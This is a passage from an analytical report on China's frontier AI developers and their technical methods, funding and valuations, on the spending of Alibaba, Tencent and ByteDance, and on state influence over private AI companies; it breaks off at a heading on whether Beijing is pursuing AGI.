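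In September 2025, DeepSeek added sparse attention to reduce computation further. A small component that requires little computation scores all the earlier tokens, and the full attention step then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In a document of 100,000 tokens, that is about 2 percent of the text.

For reasoning, DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards. The usual method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) how to do without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program checks them, and each answer's reward r becomes a score relative to the group:

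A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, and the 4 correct ones get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard for it.

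DeepSeek applied this to V3 without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) reports that the model's average score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and that it began writing longer solutions and checking its own steps. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so to make R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 good solutions, retrained V3 on these and other data, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

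Rivals adopted all three methods. Moonshot's K2, from July 2025, combines small experts with DeepSeek's attention compression. Alibaba's Qwen team used the group-scoring method for its Qwen3 models in April 2025, three months after R1. Z.ai built sparse attention into GLM-5 in February 2026, five months after DeepSeek published it. According to the *GLM-5* model card, the method greatly reduces the cost of running the model.

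### Moonshot and Z.ai scale up

The *Kimi K2* paper (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot gave it 384 experts per layer, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 256, but still selected eight, because its experiments showed that a larger pool improved the model without adding computation per token. It also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel comparisons within each attention step. This slightly reduced quality but meant that long texts took much less computation to process.

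Moonshot trained K2 with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that helps it learn more from each token than the usual method. In large models, however, Muon can make the scores inside the attention step grow until training fails. To prevent this, Moonshot checked the largest score, s, in every attention head after each adjustment. If s exceeded 100, it multiplied each of the two sets of weights that produce the scores by √(100/s), which brought the largest score back to about 100. With this fix, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its errors. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5, released the same month as K2.

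Kimi K3, from July 2026, is nearly three times as large as K2. According to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis of the three companies' strategies, the K3 team concluded that quick gains from letting models think longer had hidden how little they had scaled up pre-training, which they corrected with K3. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the same base and used much more compute for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. K3.1 Pro accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. Its score on Moonshot's private test of long programming tasks rose from 56 to 61 percent, a useful gain but a far smaller step than from K2 to K3.

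Z.ai has tried to get more out of a smaller model. The *GLM-5.3* model card attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training and reports a 50 percent gain on Z.ai's own programming test. For GLM-5.4, the company switched to a "loop transformer", which runs a group of layers several times with the same weights. Twenty layers that run twice do as much calculation as forty but need only half as much memory for weights. This should suit Chinese chips that are short of fast memory, though the repeated passes still take time. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reports that Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to outside developers on 2 December at GLM-5.3's price. Z.ai says its next model will be significantly larger.

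### Who can afford the race?

All five laboratories spend far more than they earn. Z.ai's prospectus reported revenue of 312 million yuan for 2024 and research spending of about 2.2 billion, seven times as much. Sales have grown quickly since. In August 2026, Huxiu (虎嗅) estimated, partly from market rumours, that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had combined annualised revenue of slightly over $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds actual sales over the past year. Investors nevertheless valued the three Chinese companies at about $188 billion, or roughly 90 times that revenue.

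| Laboratory | Value, August 2026 | Recent fundraising | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $71 billion | About 156 billion yuan in two rounds, June to October 2026 | Preparing to list in Shanghai |
| Z.ai | $67 billion | About 4 billion yuan from its Hong Kong listing | Seeking 15 billion yuan from a second listing, in Shanghai |
| Moonshot AI | About $50 billion | About $7.5 billion in 2026 | Planning to list |
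| MiniMax | $15 billion | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | Seeking a second listing |

郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. That is more than all private investment in Chinese AI in 2025, which was $12.4 billion according to Stan (2026) in *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*.

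DeepSeek has not published the terms, but company registers support the reported figures. The new investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, close to the 17.1 percent implied by the reported 105.5 billion yuan investment and 615.5 billion yuan valuation. Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan, or 9.5 percent of the round, and 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, found that its registered share of the vehicle is 9.6 percent. Investors in the vehicle have no votes. The first round, in June, had a similar structure, and Liang supplied about 20 billion of its 51 billion yuan himself, so he keeps control. State investors provided about 27 percent of the second round, up from 2 percent of the first (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*).

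At a meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang explained what the money is for, and a transcript leaked in July. 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) warned that software had transcribed the recording, that the text did not identify speakers and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. 李 and 温's *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026) later reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the contents. The general argument is therefore probably authentic, but individual numbers could be wrong.

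According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang said that the largest AI models used roughly 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions in China's best. DeepSeek could not afford to train one that large even if it spent all its new funding on compute. At the time, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them only recently delivered. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, a much larger gap than most published estimates suggest for Chinese models. He had reason to stress the gap because he was asking investors for money to close it, but he also had access to DeepSeek's unreleased work.

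A rough calculation supports him on cost. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 28.5 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 20,000 H100 chips could do that in about ten days. The same chips would take some 200 days to train a model with 800 billion active parameters on the same data, not counting time for experiments, failed runs or serving customers. The larger model would probably need more data as well. DeepSeek has raised another 105.5 billion yuan since the meeting, so money may limit it less than it did in May, but it still has to find the chips.

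Liang also said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of hardware in ten months, and that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover research and all other expenses. The second statement is hard to reconcile with his wish to spend the more than $7 billion from the first round within half a year. It could be true only if he was leaving out most spending on chips and data centres.

The cost of training had already driven out two companies, 01.AI and Baichuan. Chinese investors once grouped them with Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun as the "six tigers". In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, told the Chinese outlet LatePost that his company would stop training the largest models, which only big technology groups could afford. Much of its training team joined Alibaba, and 01.AI began selling business software built on other developers' models, mainly DeepSeek's. Baichuan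 turned to medical AI. Both companies had found that customers would not pay for a model slightly worse than one they could download for free.

The remaining companies may find it harder to raise money. Stan reports that Shanghai's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43 percent between late July and 21 November, just as DeepSeek and Z.ai were preparing to sell shares there. Moonshot's executives were also trying to settle a dispute with a shareholder before listing, according to a report linked in *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

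### The lead changes hands

Since January 2025, four of the five companies have led China's laboratories, alone or jointly, on at least one prominent measure. The table leaves out Alibaba, whose Qwen models competed for first place during much of 2025.

| Release | Model | Parameters | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Close to the American frontier |
| November 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | Most capable Chinese model, according to CAISI |
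| February 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5 | 744 billion | First open-weight model to score 50 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 1 trillion | Best Chinese model CAISI had tested |
| June 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | Best open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index |
| July 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Close to the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models |
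| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Second in the world on the Artificial Analysis index |
| 23 November 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.4 | – | Comparable to models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, according to Z.ai |
| Early December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | Level with Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the lead changed four times among three companies. The choice of test may explain some of these changes, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on a single tester.

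These dates allow a crude version of the removal test. If Z.ai had disappeared in June 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index would have scored seven points lower until Kimi K3 arrived about a month later. If Moonshot had disappeared before releasing K3.1 Pro in October, no Chinese model would have reached the same score until M4, about six weeks later. Both delays are short compared with the two-year or five-year periods over which a chip shortage could matter.

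These estimates are probably too low, because the laboratories learn from one another. M4 might have been worse if Moonshot had never published anything, and K2 would certainly have been different without DeepSeek's attention compression. Rivals can easily replace a laboratory's models once they have read its papers, but someone may still have to come up with the next useful idea.

Without DeepSeek, China would probably still have had a strong reasoning model at about the same time. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, on the same day in January 2025 that DeepSeek released R1, and the two teams had reached similar results separately. But no rival had an equivalent of DeepSeek's attention compression ready when it appeared in 2024, and Moonshot's K2 adopted it more than a year later. If DeepSeek had disappeared before 2024, other Chinese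 developers might therefore have had higher running costs for many months, though they would keep the method if DeepSeek disappeared now.

China's progress did not visibly slow after 01.AI and Baichuan stopped competing, which also fits the view that laboratories are replaceable. But both were already behind the leaders, so their exit is weaker evidence of what would happen if the best laboratory closed.

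DeepSeek is the most likely exception, mostly because of its work on hardware. According to the leaked transcript, Huawei had provided 16,000 of its new 950 chips for adapting DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek was developing a programming tool to make such work cheaper. If the tool succeeds, other developers could move to Chinese chips more easily, so losing DeepSeek before then might delay them all. But Z.ai and others also adapt their models to Chinese chips, so the delay might be months rather than years. It would be longer if several laboratories failed together, which is a real possibility because they all depend on the same investors and scarce chips.

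## What do Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other large companies contribute?

Alibaba and Tencent train their own models, invest in the independent laboratories they compete with, rent out chips and run apps with hundreds of millions of users. ByteDance invests less in other laboratories but earns more from AI models than any other Chinese company. Losing any one of these companies would harm Chinese AI in several areas at once, though probably less than one would expect from its budget, because competitors could take over much of its work.

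### Landlord, shareholder and rival

A large company can have up to five roles in frontier AI. It can train models, invest in laboratories, and offer models to people who already use its shopping, search or messaging app. It can also rent out chips as a cloud provider, which earns it money whichever laboratory is ahead. The fifth role is designing AI chips. Alibaba and Baidu do this, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia.

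The roles support one another. A company that downloads a free Qwen model may rent Alibaba's chips to run it. Tencent earns part of its return on AI through advertising. Its marketing revenue rose 22 percent to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and Tencent credits AI with making the advertisements more effective. According to an analysis on 虎嗅, published counts of AI revenue exclude this advertising revenue.

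Company announcements, prospectuses and press reports show how closely the large companies are tied to the five laboratories.

| Laboratory | Large companies that have invested | Reported agreements and talks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tencent, CATL | Huawei provides chips for adapting models |
| Moonshot AI | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan | In talks to share revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google |
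| Z.ai | Alibaba, Tencent, Ant Group, Meituan, Xiaomi | Amazon sells access to GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | Alibaba, Tencent, miHoYo | – |
| StepFun | Tencent | – |

Alibaba's largest known stake is in Moonshot. In 2024 it disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of the company. Part of that payment was reportedly credit for Alibaba's cloud service. Moonshot has issued many new shares since, so Alibaba's percentage is probably smaller now. At Moonshot's August 2026 valuation of about $50 billion, 10 percent of the company is worth about 34 billion yuan, more than Alibaba's operating profit for the September quarter.

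Some of the money that cloud companies invest in AI laboratories returns to them as revenue, because the laboratories spend part of it on renting the companies' chips. Alibaba says that AI laboratories' training and use of models is one source of growth in its cloud revenue. Such sales are real, but they depend on investors continuing to fund the laboratories.

A stake doesn't necessarily bring control. Tencent has no votes through its DeepSeek investment vehicle, and Moonshot's Kimi competes directly with Alibaba's Qwen. Moonshot wants up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from Kimi K3 on their clouds. Most customers can't run a model as large as K3 themselves, so Moonshot needs large cloud companies to reach them, but those companies don't have to be Chinese.

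### Alibaba

Alibaba reorganised its AI business in the June quarter of 2026. According to its results announcement, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (阿里巴巴, 2026), one new division combines the cloud business with the chip unit, and another combines the model laboratory with the Qwen apps. Alibaba therefore publishes separate results for renting out compute and for making models, which few large companies do.

*云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud and chip division had revenue of 61 billion yuan in the September quarter, up 53 percent, and an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion. The company's laboratory and apps had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion, three times the loss of a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the loss to spending on AI research and the cost of running the Qwen app, whose users consume more compute as they give it longer tasks.

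Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. The total for those six months was nearly a third of the 380 billion yuan it had once planned to spend over three years. Alibaba also raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investment, was negative 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter.

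Alibaba's newest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 71 billion of them for each token, and is available only through the company's own services. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. But Alibaba had first released the weights of a Max model only three months earlier, with Qwen3.8-Max in August, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba says it will still release smaller Qwen4 models.

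The likely motive is commercial. Once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can sell access to it, and Alibaba's laboratory is losing more than ten billion yuan a quarter. The smaller models matter more to the wider community, since few outside developers could train or even run the largest one. If Alibaba stopped releasing the smaller models too, laboratories that refine Qwen would have to switch to another family of base models.

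Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is a good model but not the best overall. In Alibaba's own comparison, it came first on 4 of 16 tests. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming test, by 75.7 to 74.2. On command-line work, it scored 48.5, well behind Claude at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Alibaba holds shares in the company that makes Kimi.

The gain in efficiency may matter more. The model's predecessor used 95 billion parameters per token, and on Alibaba's internal office-work test Qwen4-Max needs 24 to 35 percent fewer tokens per task. Multiplying the two changes gives

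(71 / 95) × (0.65 to 0.76) ≈ 0.49 to 0.57

so a task takes roughly half as much calculation as before. Alibaba reports a 62 percent fall in the average cost of a task, which also reflects lower prices. For a company short of chips, halving the work per task is worth about as much as doubling the chips that serve customers, provided the improvement carries over from the internal test to real work.

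### Tencent

Tencent's Hunyuan models, now called Hy, were for years less prominent than Qwen or DeepSeek's models. The newest, Hy4, came out in November 2026. Tencent said in its third-quarter results announcement that Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models at its release on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for multi-step tasks. That ranking is from a single day, 6 November, before Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 and M4 appeared.

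Tencent's most unusual strength is its distribution. WeChat, its messaging and payment app, has 1.449 billion monthly accounts, and 30 million people a day use the AI assistant inside it. WorkBuddy, Tencent's office assistant, has more than ten million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens a day. 李 (2026) reports in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* that WorkBuddy's annualised revenue passed $500 million, based on a single week's sales.

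New AI products reduced Tencent's operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure for the same quarter of 2025 and well above Alibaba's.

That figure excludes about 86 billion yuan that Tencent paid in advance for compute, which its accounts record under operating cash flow rather than capital expenditure. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been 16.9 billion without these prepayments. Comparing companies only by capital expenditure would therefore miss more than half of what Tencent paid for compute and other long-lived assets that quarter. Adding prepayments and capital expenditure across several quarters could count some spending twice, because some prepayments may become capital expenditure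 once the equipment arrives.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, the company behind the video apps Douyin and TikTok, uses the name Doubao for both its chatbot and the models it sells through its cloud service, Volcano Engine. Its research group, Seed, develops the models and publishes some of its methods. In March 2025, Seed and Tsinghua University released DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that skips problems on which a model's answers are all right or all wrong. The team demonstrated it on a Qwen model.

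ByteDance is easy to underrate because it keeps most of its flagship models closed and, as a private company, doesn't publish quarterly accounts. Measures of commercial scale give a very different picture from the open-model rankings:

- **Revenue.** ByteDance's AI models brought in about $4 billion a year at the rate of July 2026, the most of any Chinese developer and well ahead of Alibaba's $2.4 billion in August.
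- **Use.** Doubao's chatbot has more than 200 million daily users. In June, customers and ByteDance's own apps together ran more than 180 trillion tokens a day through Doubao models.
- **Cloud share.** Volcano Engine handles 49.5 percent of the tokens that Chinese public cloud services process for large models.
- **Borrowing.** In September, ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion abroad from about 30 banks.

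Tencent calls WorkBuddy the most used AI product in China, with 100 trillion tokens a day, while Doubao's total is 180 trillion. Tencent's claim can still be true, because WorkBuddy is one app and the Doubao figure covers a family of models. Company figures are also hard to check against national totals. China's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion tokens a day for the entire country in March, and Caixin Global (2026) puts Doubao's use that month at more than 120 trillion a day. If the two counts covered the same kinds of use, everyone else would account for less than 15 percent of the national total. More likely, they cover different kinds.

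Heavy use also brings in little money. The Doubao chatbot reportedly earns less than a million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. That is at most about $54 million a year, or just over one percent of ByteDance's AI revenue, so nearly all of that revenue must come from businesses and other products. Douyin earns an estimated billion yuan a day from advertising, so ByteDance can afford to offer the chatbot for free. When ByteDance tested subscriptions at 68 to 500 yuan in May, users worried that it would make the free version worse.

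ByteDance has the users, money and engineering capacity to run AI on a scale that no independent Chinese laboratory approaches, though this doesn't prove that it has a better language model than Moonshot or Alibaba. Its strongest work may also lie outside language. Its video generator, Seedance, fits directly into Douyin, and rankings of text models don't cover it.

### Baidu and the late entrants

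Baidu, China's main search company, moved first, launching its Ernie chatbot in March 2023. It released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 and announced Ernie 5.0, with 2.4 trillion parameters, that November. It still has a large cloud business and its own chips, but its models have rarely been near the top of recent rankings. In May 2026 its chief executive, Robin Li, told developers that applications and agents would lead the next phase of AI and that selling model subscriptions was becoming less important. He may be right, but this view also favors Baidu, since its models have fallen behind.

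Several companies from other industries now train large models too. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the phone maker Xiaomi, the food-delivery company Meituan and the game company miHoYo to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games. Meituan's LongCat-Flash, released in September 2025, has 560 billion parameters and uses more of them for difficult tokens than for easy ones. Xiaomi can build its MiMo models into its phones, cars and household appliances. Kuaishou, a rival of Douyin, concentrates on video. It moved its video generator, Kling, into a separate company worth more than $20 billion, at a time when Kuaishou itself was worth about $30 billion.

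These companies make China's AI developers harder to count, but they also make it easier to replace any developer that drops out. Meituan has shown that a delivery company with cash and capable engineers can start competing within a few years. Keeping up is harder, and a company whose main business is delivering meals could decide to stop developing AI.

### 932 billion yuan

The best public estimate of what all this costs comes from *Examining China's AI Financing*, published by the American research firm Rhodium Group on 17 September 2026. Rhodium expects Chinese capital expenditure on AI to rise 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It estimates American data centre investment at about $800 billion in 2026, so China spends about 17 percent as much as the United States. Rhodium gives the range as 15 to 20 percent.

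The study surveyed 13 companies, which it describes as listed:

| Type | Companies |
|---|---|
| Internet and cloud groups | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu |
| Huawei and telecoms companies | Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Frontier laboratories | Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Data centre operators | GDS, VNET, RangeIDC, Aofei |

Huawei is in fact unlisted, though it publishes annual accounts. ByteDance is not among the 13, but Rhodium identifies its increased spending plan as the biggest contributor to growth in 2026. The total therefore combines company accounts with plans and reports that outsiders can't check in the same way.

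Rhodium's forecast of 932 billion yuan for 2026 is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of actual spending. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year, and Alibaba and Tencent spent another 132 billion in the third quarter. These published results account for about 340 billion yuan, or 36 percent of the forecast, and include some spending unrelated to AI. Most of the rest consists of fourth-quarter plans and spending by the telecoms companies, Huawei and ByteDance.

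Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations by 16 billion. (Some summaries present these figures as a year-on-year comparison, but the first covers twelve months and the second six.) Free cash flow at the large American companies also fell, from $191 billion to $14 billion. The American companies covered the shortfall by issuing bonds, while the Chinese groups have relied on their own cash and bank loans. Bank loans are cheap in China and require less disclosure than bonds, which leaves analysts with less public evidence. The laboratories have few assets that a bank would accept as security, and depend on selling shares.

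Revenue from models covers less than 8 percent of the spending. The calculation is simple:

$10.7 billion / $139 billion ≈ 7.7 percent

The ratio's numerator is the annualised revenue of seven developers, which 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) lists as Alibaba, ByteDance, Kuaishou, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Only three of the seven are among the 13 companies surveyed for spending, so the ratio compares two industry totals and is little help in judging whether any particular company is spending more than it can afford. It also compares one year's revenue with the cost of equipment that will last several years.

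The ratio also leaves out income from renting out compute. Alibaba's revenue from AI-related products, which includes compute for outside customers, was 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter. At that rate, these products would bring in almost $11 billion a year, about as much as the models of all seven developers. Some of this is the circular money described above, but Alibaba also sells to carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies. The owners of compute are clearly in a better position than the 8 percent figure suggests, but their margins are thin. Alibaba's cloud business had an adjusted profit margin of 10 percent in the first half of 2026, while those of Amazon and Google had operating margins of 39 and 34 percent.

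Logan Wright, who co-wrote the study, thinks finance will probably limit Chinese AI more than chips will in the long run (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). There is good reason to think so, because the cash for AI comes largely from shopping, games and advertising, and Chinese households are spending cautiously. Profit at Alibaba's e-commerce business fell 44 percent in its last financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

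Evidence from the past two years suggests that chip supply limits these companies sooner than cash does. Tencent's capital expenditure fell during 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips, although it had plenty of cash. Spending surged in 2026 as supplies from SMIC and Nvidia improved. On 19 November, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might lower its long-term compute targets and investment plans because of changing rules on compute. He expected investment to peak in 2027 and early 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028 as Alibaba's own chips become more plentiful.

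The gap between China and the United States is smaller in data centre capacity than in budgets. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on an analysis by the credit-rating agency Moody's, gives China 28 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and the United States 52. China therefore has more than half the American capacity, compared with 17 percent for budgets. The capacity figures include ordinary data centres built over many years, and land and construction cost less in China. The figures do not measure the quality of the chips inside.

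### What if Alibaba disappeared?

Losing Moonshot just before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro would have set China back about six weeks on one leading measure. Alibaba is much larger, and losing it would remove a developer, a supplier of rented computing power, an investor and a distributor at once.

Start with its spending. At the pace of the June and September quarters, Alibaba spends about 236 billion yuan a year, a quarter of Rhodium's total for China. What happens without it depends on whether money or equipment is scarcer:

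new compute = min(M, S)

Here M is the amount companies are able and willing to spend, and S is the value of the chips and other equipment they can obtain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 1,000 and S is 700. If Alibaba's spending of 250 is removed, M falls to 750, but competitors buy the chips Alibaba would have bought, so new compute stays at 700. If S is instead 1,100, the same loss cuts new compute by a quarter, from 1,000 to 750.

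If Wright is right about finance, Alibaba is much more critical than it would be in a country that mainly lacks chips. In the worst case, nobody replaces its spending and progress slows in proportion to new compute, so China loses a quarter of two years, or six months. If competitors replace half of the spending and progress depends only half on new compute, China loses a month and a half. The lower figure is more plausible while chips remain scarce. However, competitors could not so easily obtain Alibaba's own chip designs if its chip unit disappeared too.

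The other roles are easier to fill. DeepSeek, for example, would still have raised more than nine-tenths of its second funding round without Tencent. Developers who build on Qwen could move to models from DeepSeek or Z.ai, though they would have fewer small models to choose from. Shoppers would find another app, which would affect the profits of Alibaba's competitors more than it would affect frontier AI.

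The sudden loss of a cloud provider's existing data centres would be worse than an end to its new spending. Every tenant's training runs and customer services would stop on the same day, and competitors may have no spare chips, whereas when a laboratory closes, others can use its chips. The delay might last weeks for a laboratory that rents from several providers and months for one that doesn't. A provider's bankruptcy would do far less harm, because a new owner would keep the machines running.

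If ByteDance disappeared, fewer laboratories would lose their cloud provider, because it uses much of its compute for its own products. But if its customers moved to other clouds, processing their 180 trillion tokens a day would compete for chips with everyone else's training. Closing the free chatbot would release much of that capacity again. This would inconvenience its 200 million users but have very little effect on frontier research.

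## What part do the state, public laboratories and the military play?

None of China's leading models now comes from a public laboratory. The state still matters because public universities train most of the researchers, state funds own stakes in several companies, and regulators decide which AI services can open to the public. It is much less clear how closely the leading companies work with the armed forces. The US Department of Defense lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as Chinese military companies but has published very little evidence for this.

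### Public laboratories and universities

In 2021, public laboratories were among China's main builders of large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, released Wudao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, built the 200-billion-parameter Pangu-α with Huawei and Peking University, and worked with Baidu on a 260-billion-parameter model. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the national research organisation, had a 100-billion-parameter model called Zidong Taichu.

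Companies have since overtaken all of them, probably because they can pay more for chips and staff. Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, stayed competitive longest. Its InternLM group was in the third tier of the Interconnects ranking in summer 2025, and BAAI received an honourable mention. Neither appeared in the later test rankings. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai laboratory released Intern-S1, a scientific model. It built the model by taking Qwen3, from the private company Alibaba, and training it further, largely on scientific data.

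| Institution | Main contributions | Near the frontier in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM models, scientific models, the OpenCompass collection of model tests | Not in general-purpose models |
| BAAI | Wudao, and the BGE models that match texts by meaning | No |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Pangu-α, and a large computing cluster built with Huawei | Probably not |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zidong Taichu, and the chip designer Cambricon, which grew out of one of its institutes | Probably not in models |
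| Tsinghua University | Z.ai, many founders and researchers, joint work with ByteDance | Yes, through companies |
| Peking University | Pangu-α, researchers, joint work with DeepSeek on sparse attention | Yes, through companies |

China's frontier progress would probably not slow noticeably within six months if the public laboratories stopped releasing models. An end to teaching at Tsinghua and Peking universities would also have little effect at first, but after five years it might slow progress more than the loss of any single company would, because every laboratory recruits from the two universities and none could replace a missing generation of graduates by hiring.

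Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) produced the most detailed survey of these institutions, *China's Advanced AI Research*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched Chinese-language sources for organisations working towards broadly capable AI, and chose about 30 for their standing, achievements, publications and declared aims. A third of these organisations worked on conventional models, a third on brain-inspired AI, and a third on brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips.

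The team then added speakers from conferences on general AI, scientists whose email addresses tied them to the brain-inspired institutes, and authors found by keyword search in a database of Chinese journals. Analysts can use the resulting database of people and organisations to map who works and publishes with whom. The team eventually aimed to build a "watchboard", a system that alerts analysts when a listed name or technology appears in the news.

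Later developments allow a rough check on the method. Of the eight Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis chart from December 2026, three (Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent) were on the 2022 list, three did not yet exist, and two (Z.ai and MiniMax) existed but had no entry. However, the study did name Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie as one of BAAI's leaders, so tracking people may give earlier warning than tracking institutions. Declared aims were a poor guide, since using them put Bohai University, a provincial university with a few enthusiasts for general AI, on the same list as Alibaba.

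### How the state influences private companies

State money is the best-documented form of influence. State investors put roughly 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second funding round, and Shanghai state funds have invested in StepFun. Local governments also subsidise computing and data. In 2023, Beijing's city government promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers and create open training datasets, and Anhui province offered subsidies worth millions of dollars to some winners of an AI competition.

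DeepSeek's new investors have no votes, but even a small stake can carry special rights. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The stake and the board seat are on record, but any influence the director has over which models ByteDance trains is inferred.

Registration gives the Cyberspace Administration of China power over products. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must assess the model's answers for political and other risks. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The rules and the lists of registered services are public, so analysts can see that the regulator is able to delay a launch, but rarely whether it has used that power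 to change a company's research.

Guidance on chips is harder to document because officials often give it privately. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia chip made for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Tencent's spending rose in 2026 partly because its supply of Nvidia chips improved, so the guidance may have been temporary or selective.

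The Communist Party also has a formal presence inside companies. Its constitution requires a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires businesses to support that organisation's activities. In state-owned companies, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. This is not a general requirement for private companies, so having a party committee at Alibaba or Tencent does not show that the committee directs AI research. Executives may still follow the party's wishes without receiving an order, because they know it controls the regulators, the courts and the state banks, and can restrict researchers' travel.

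### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

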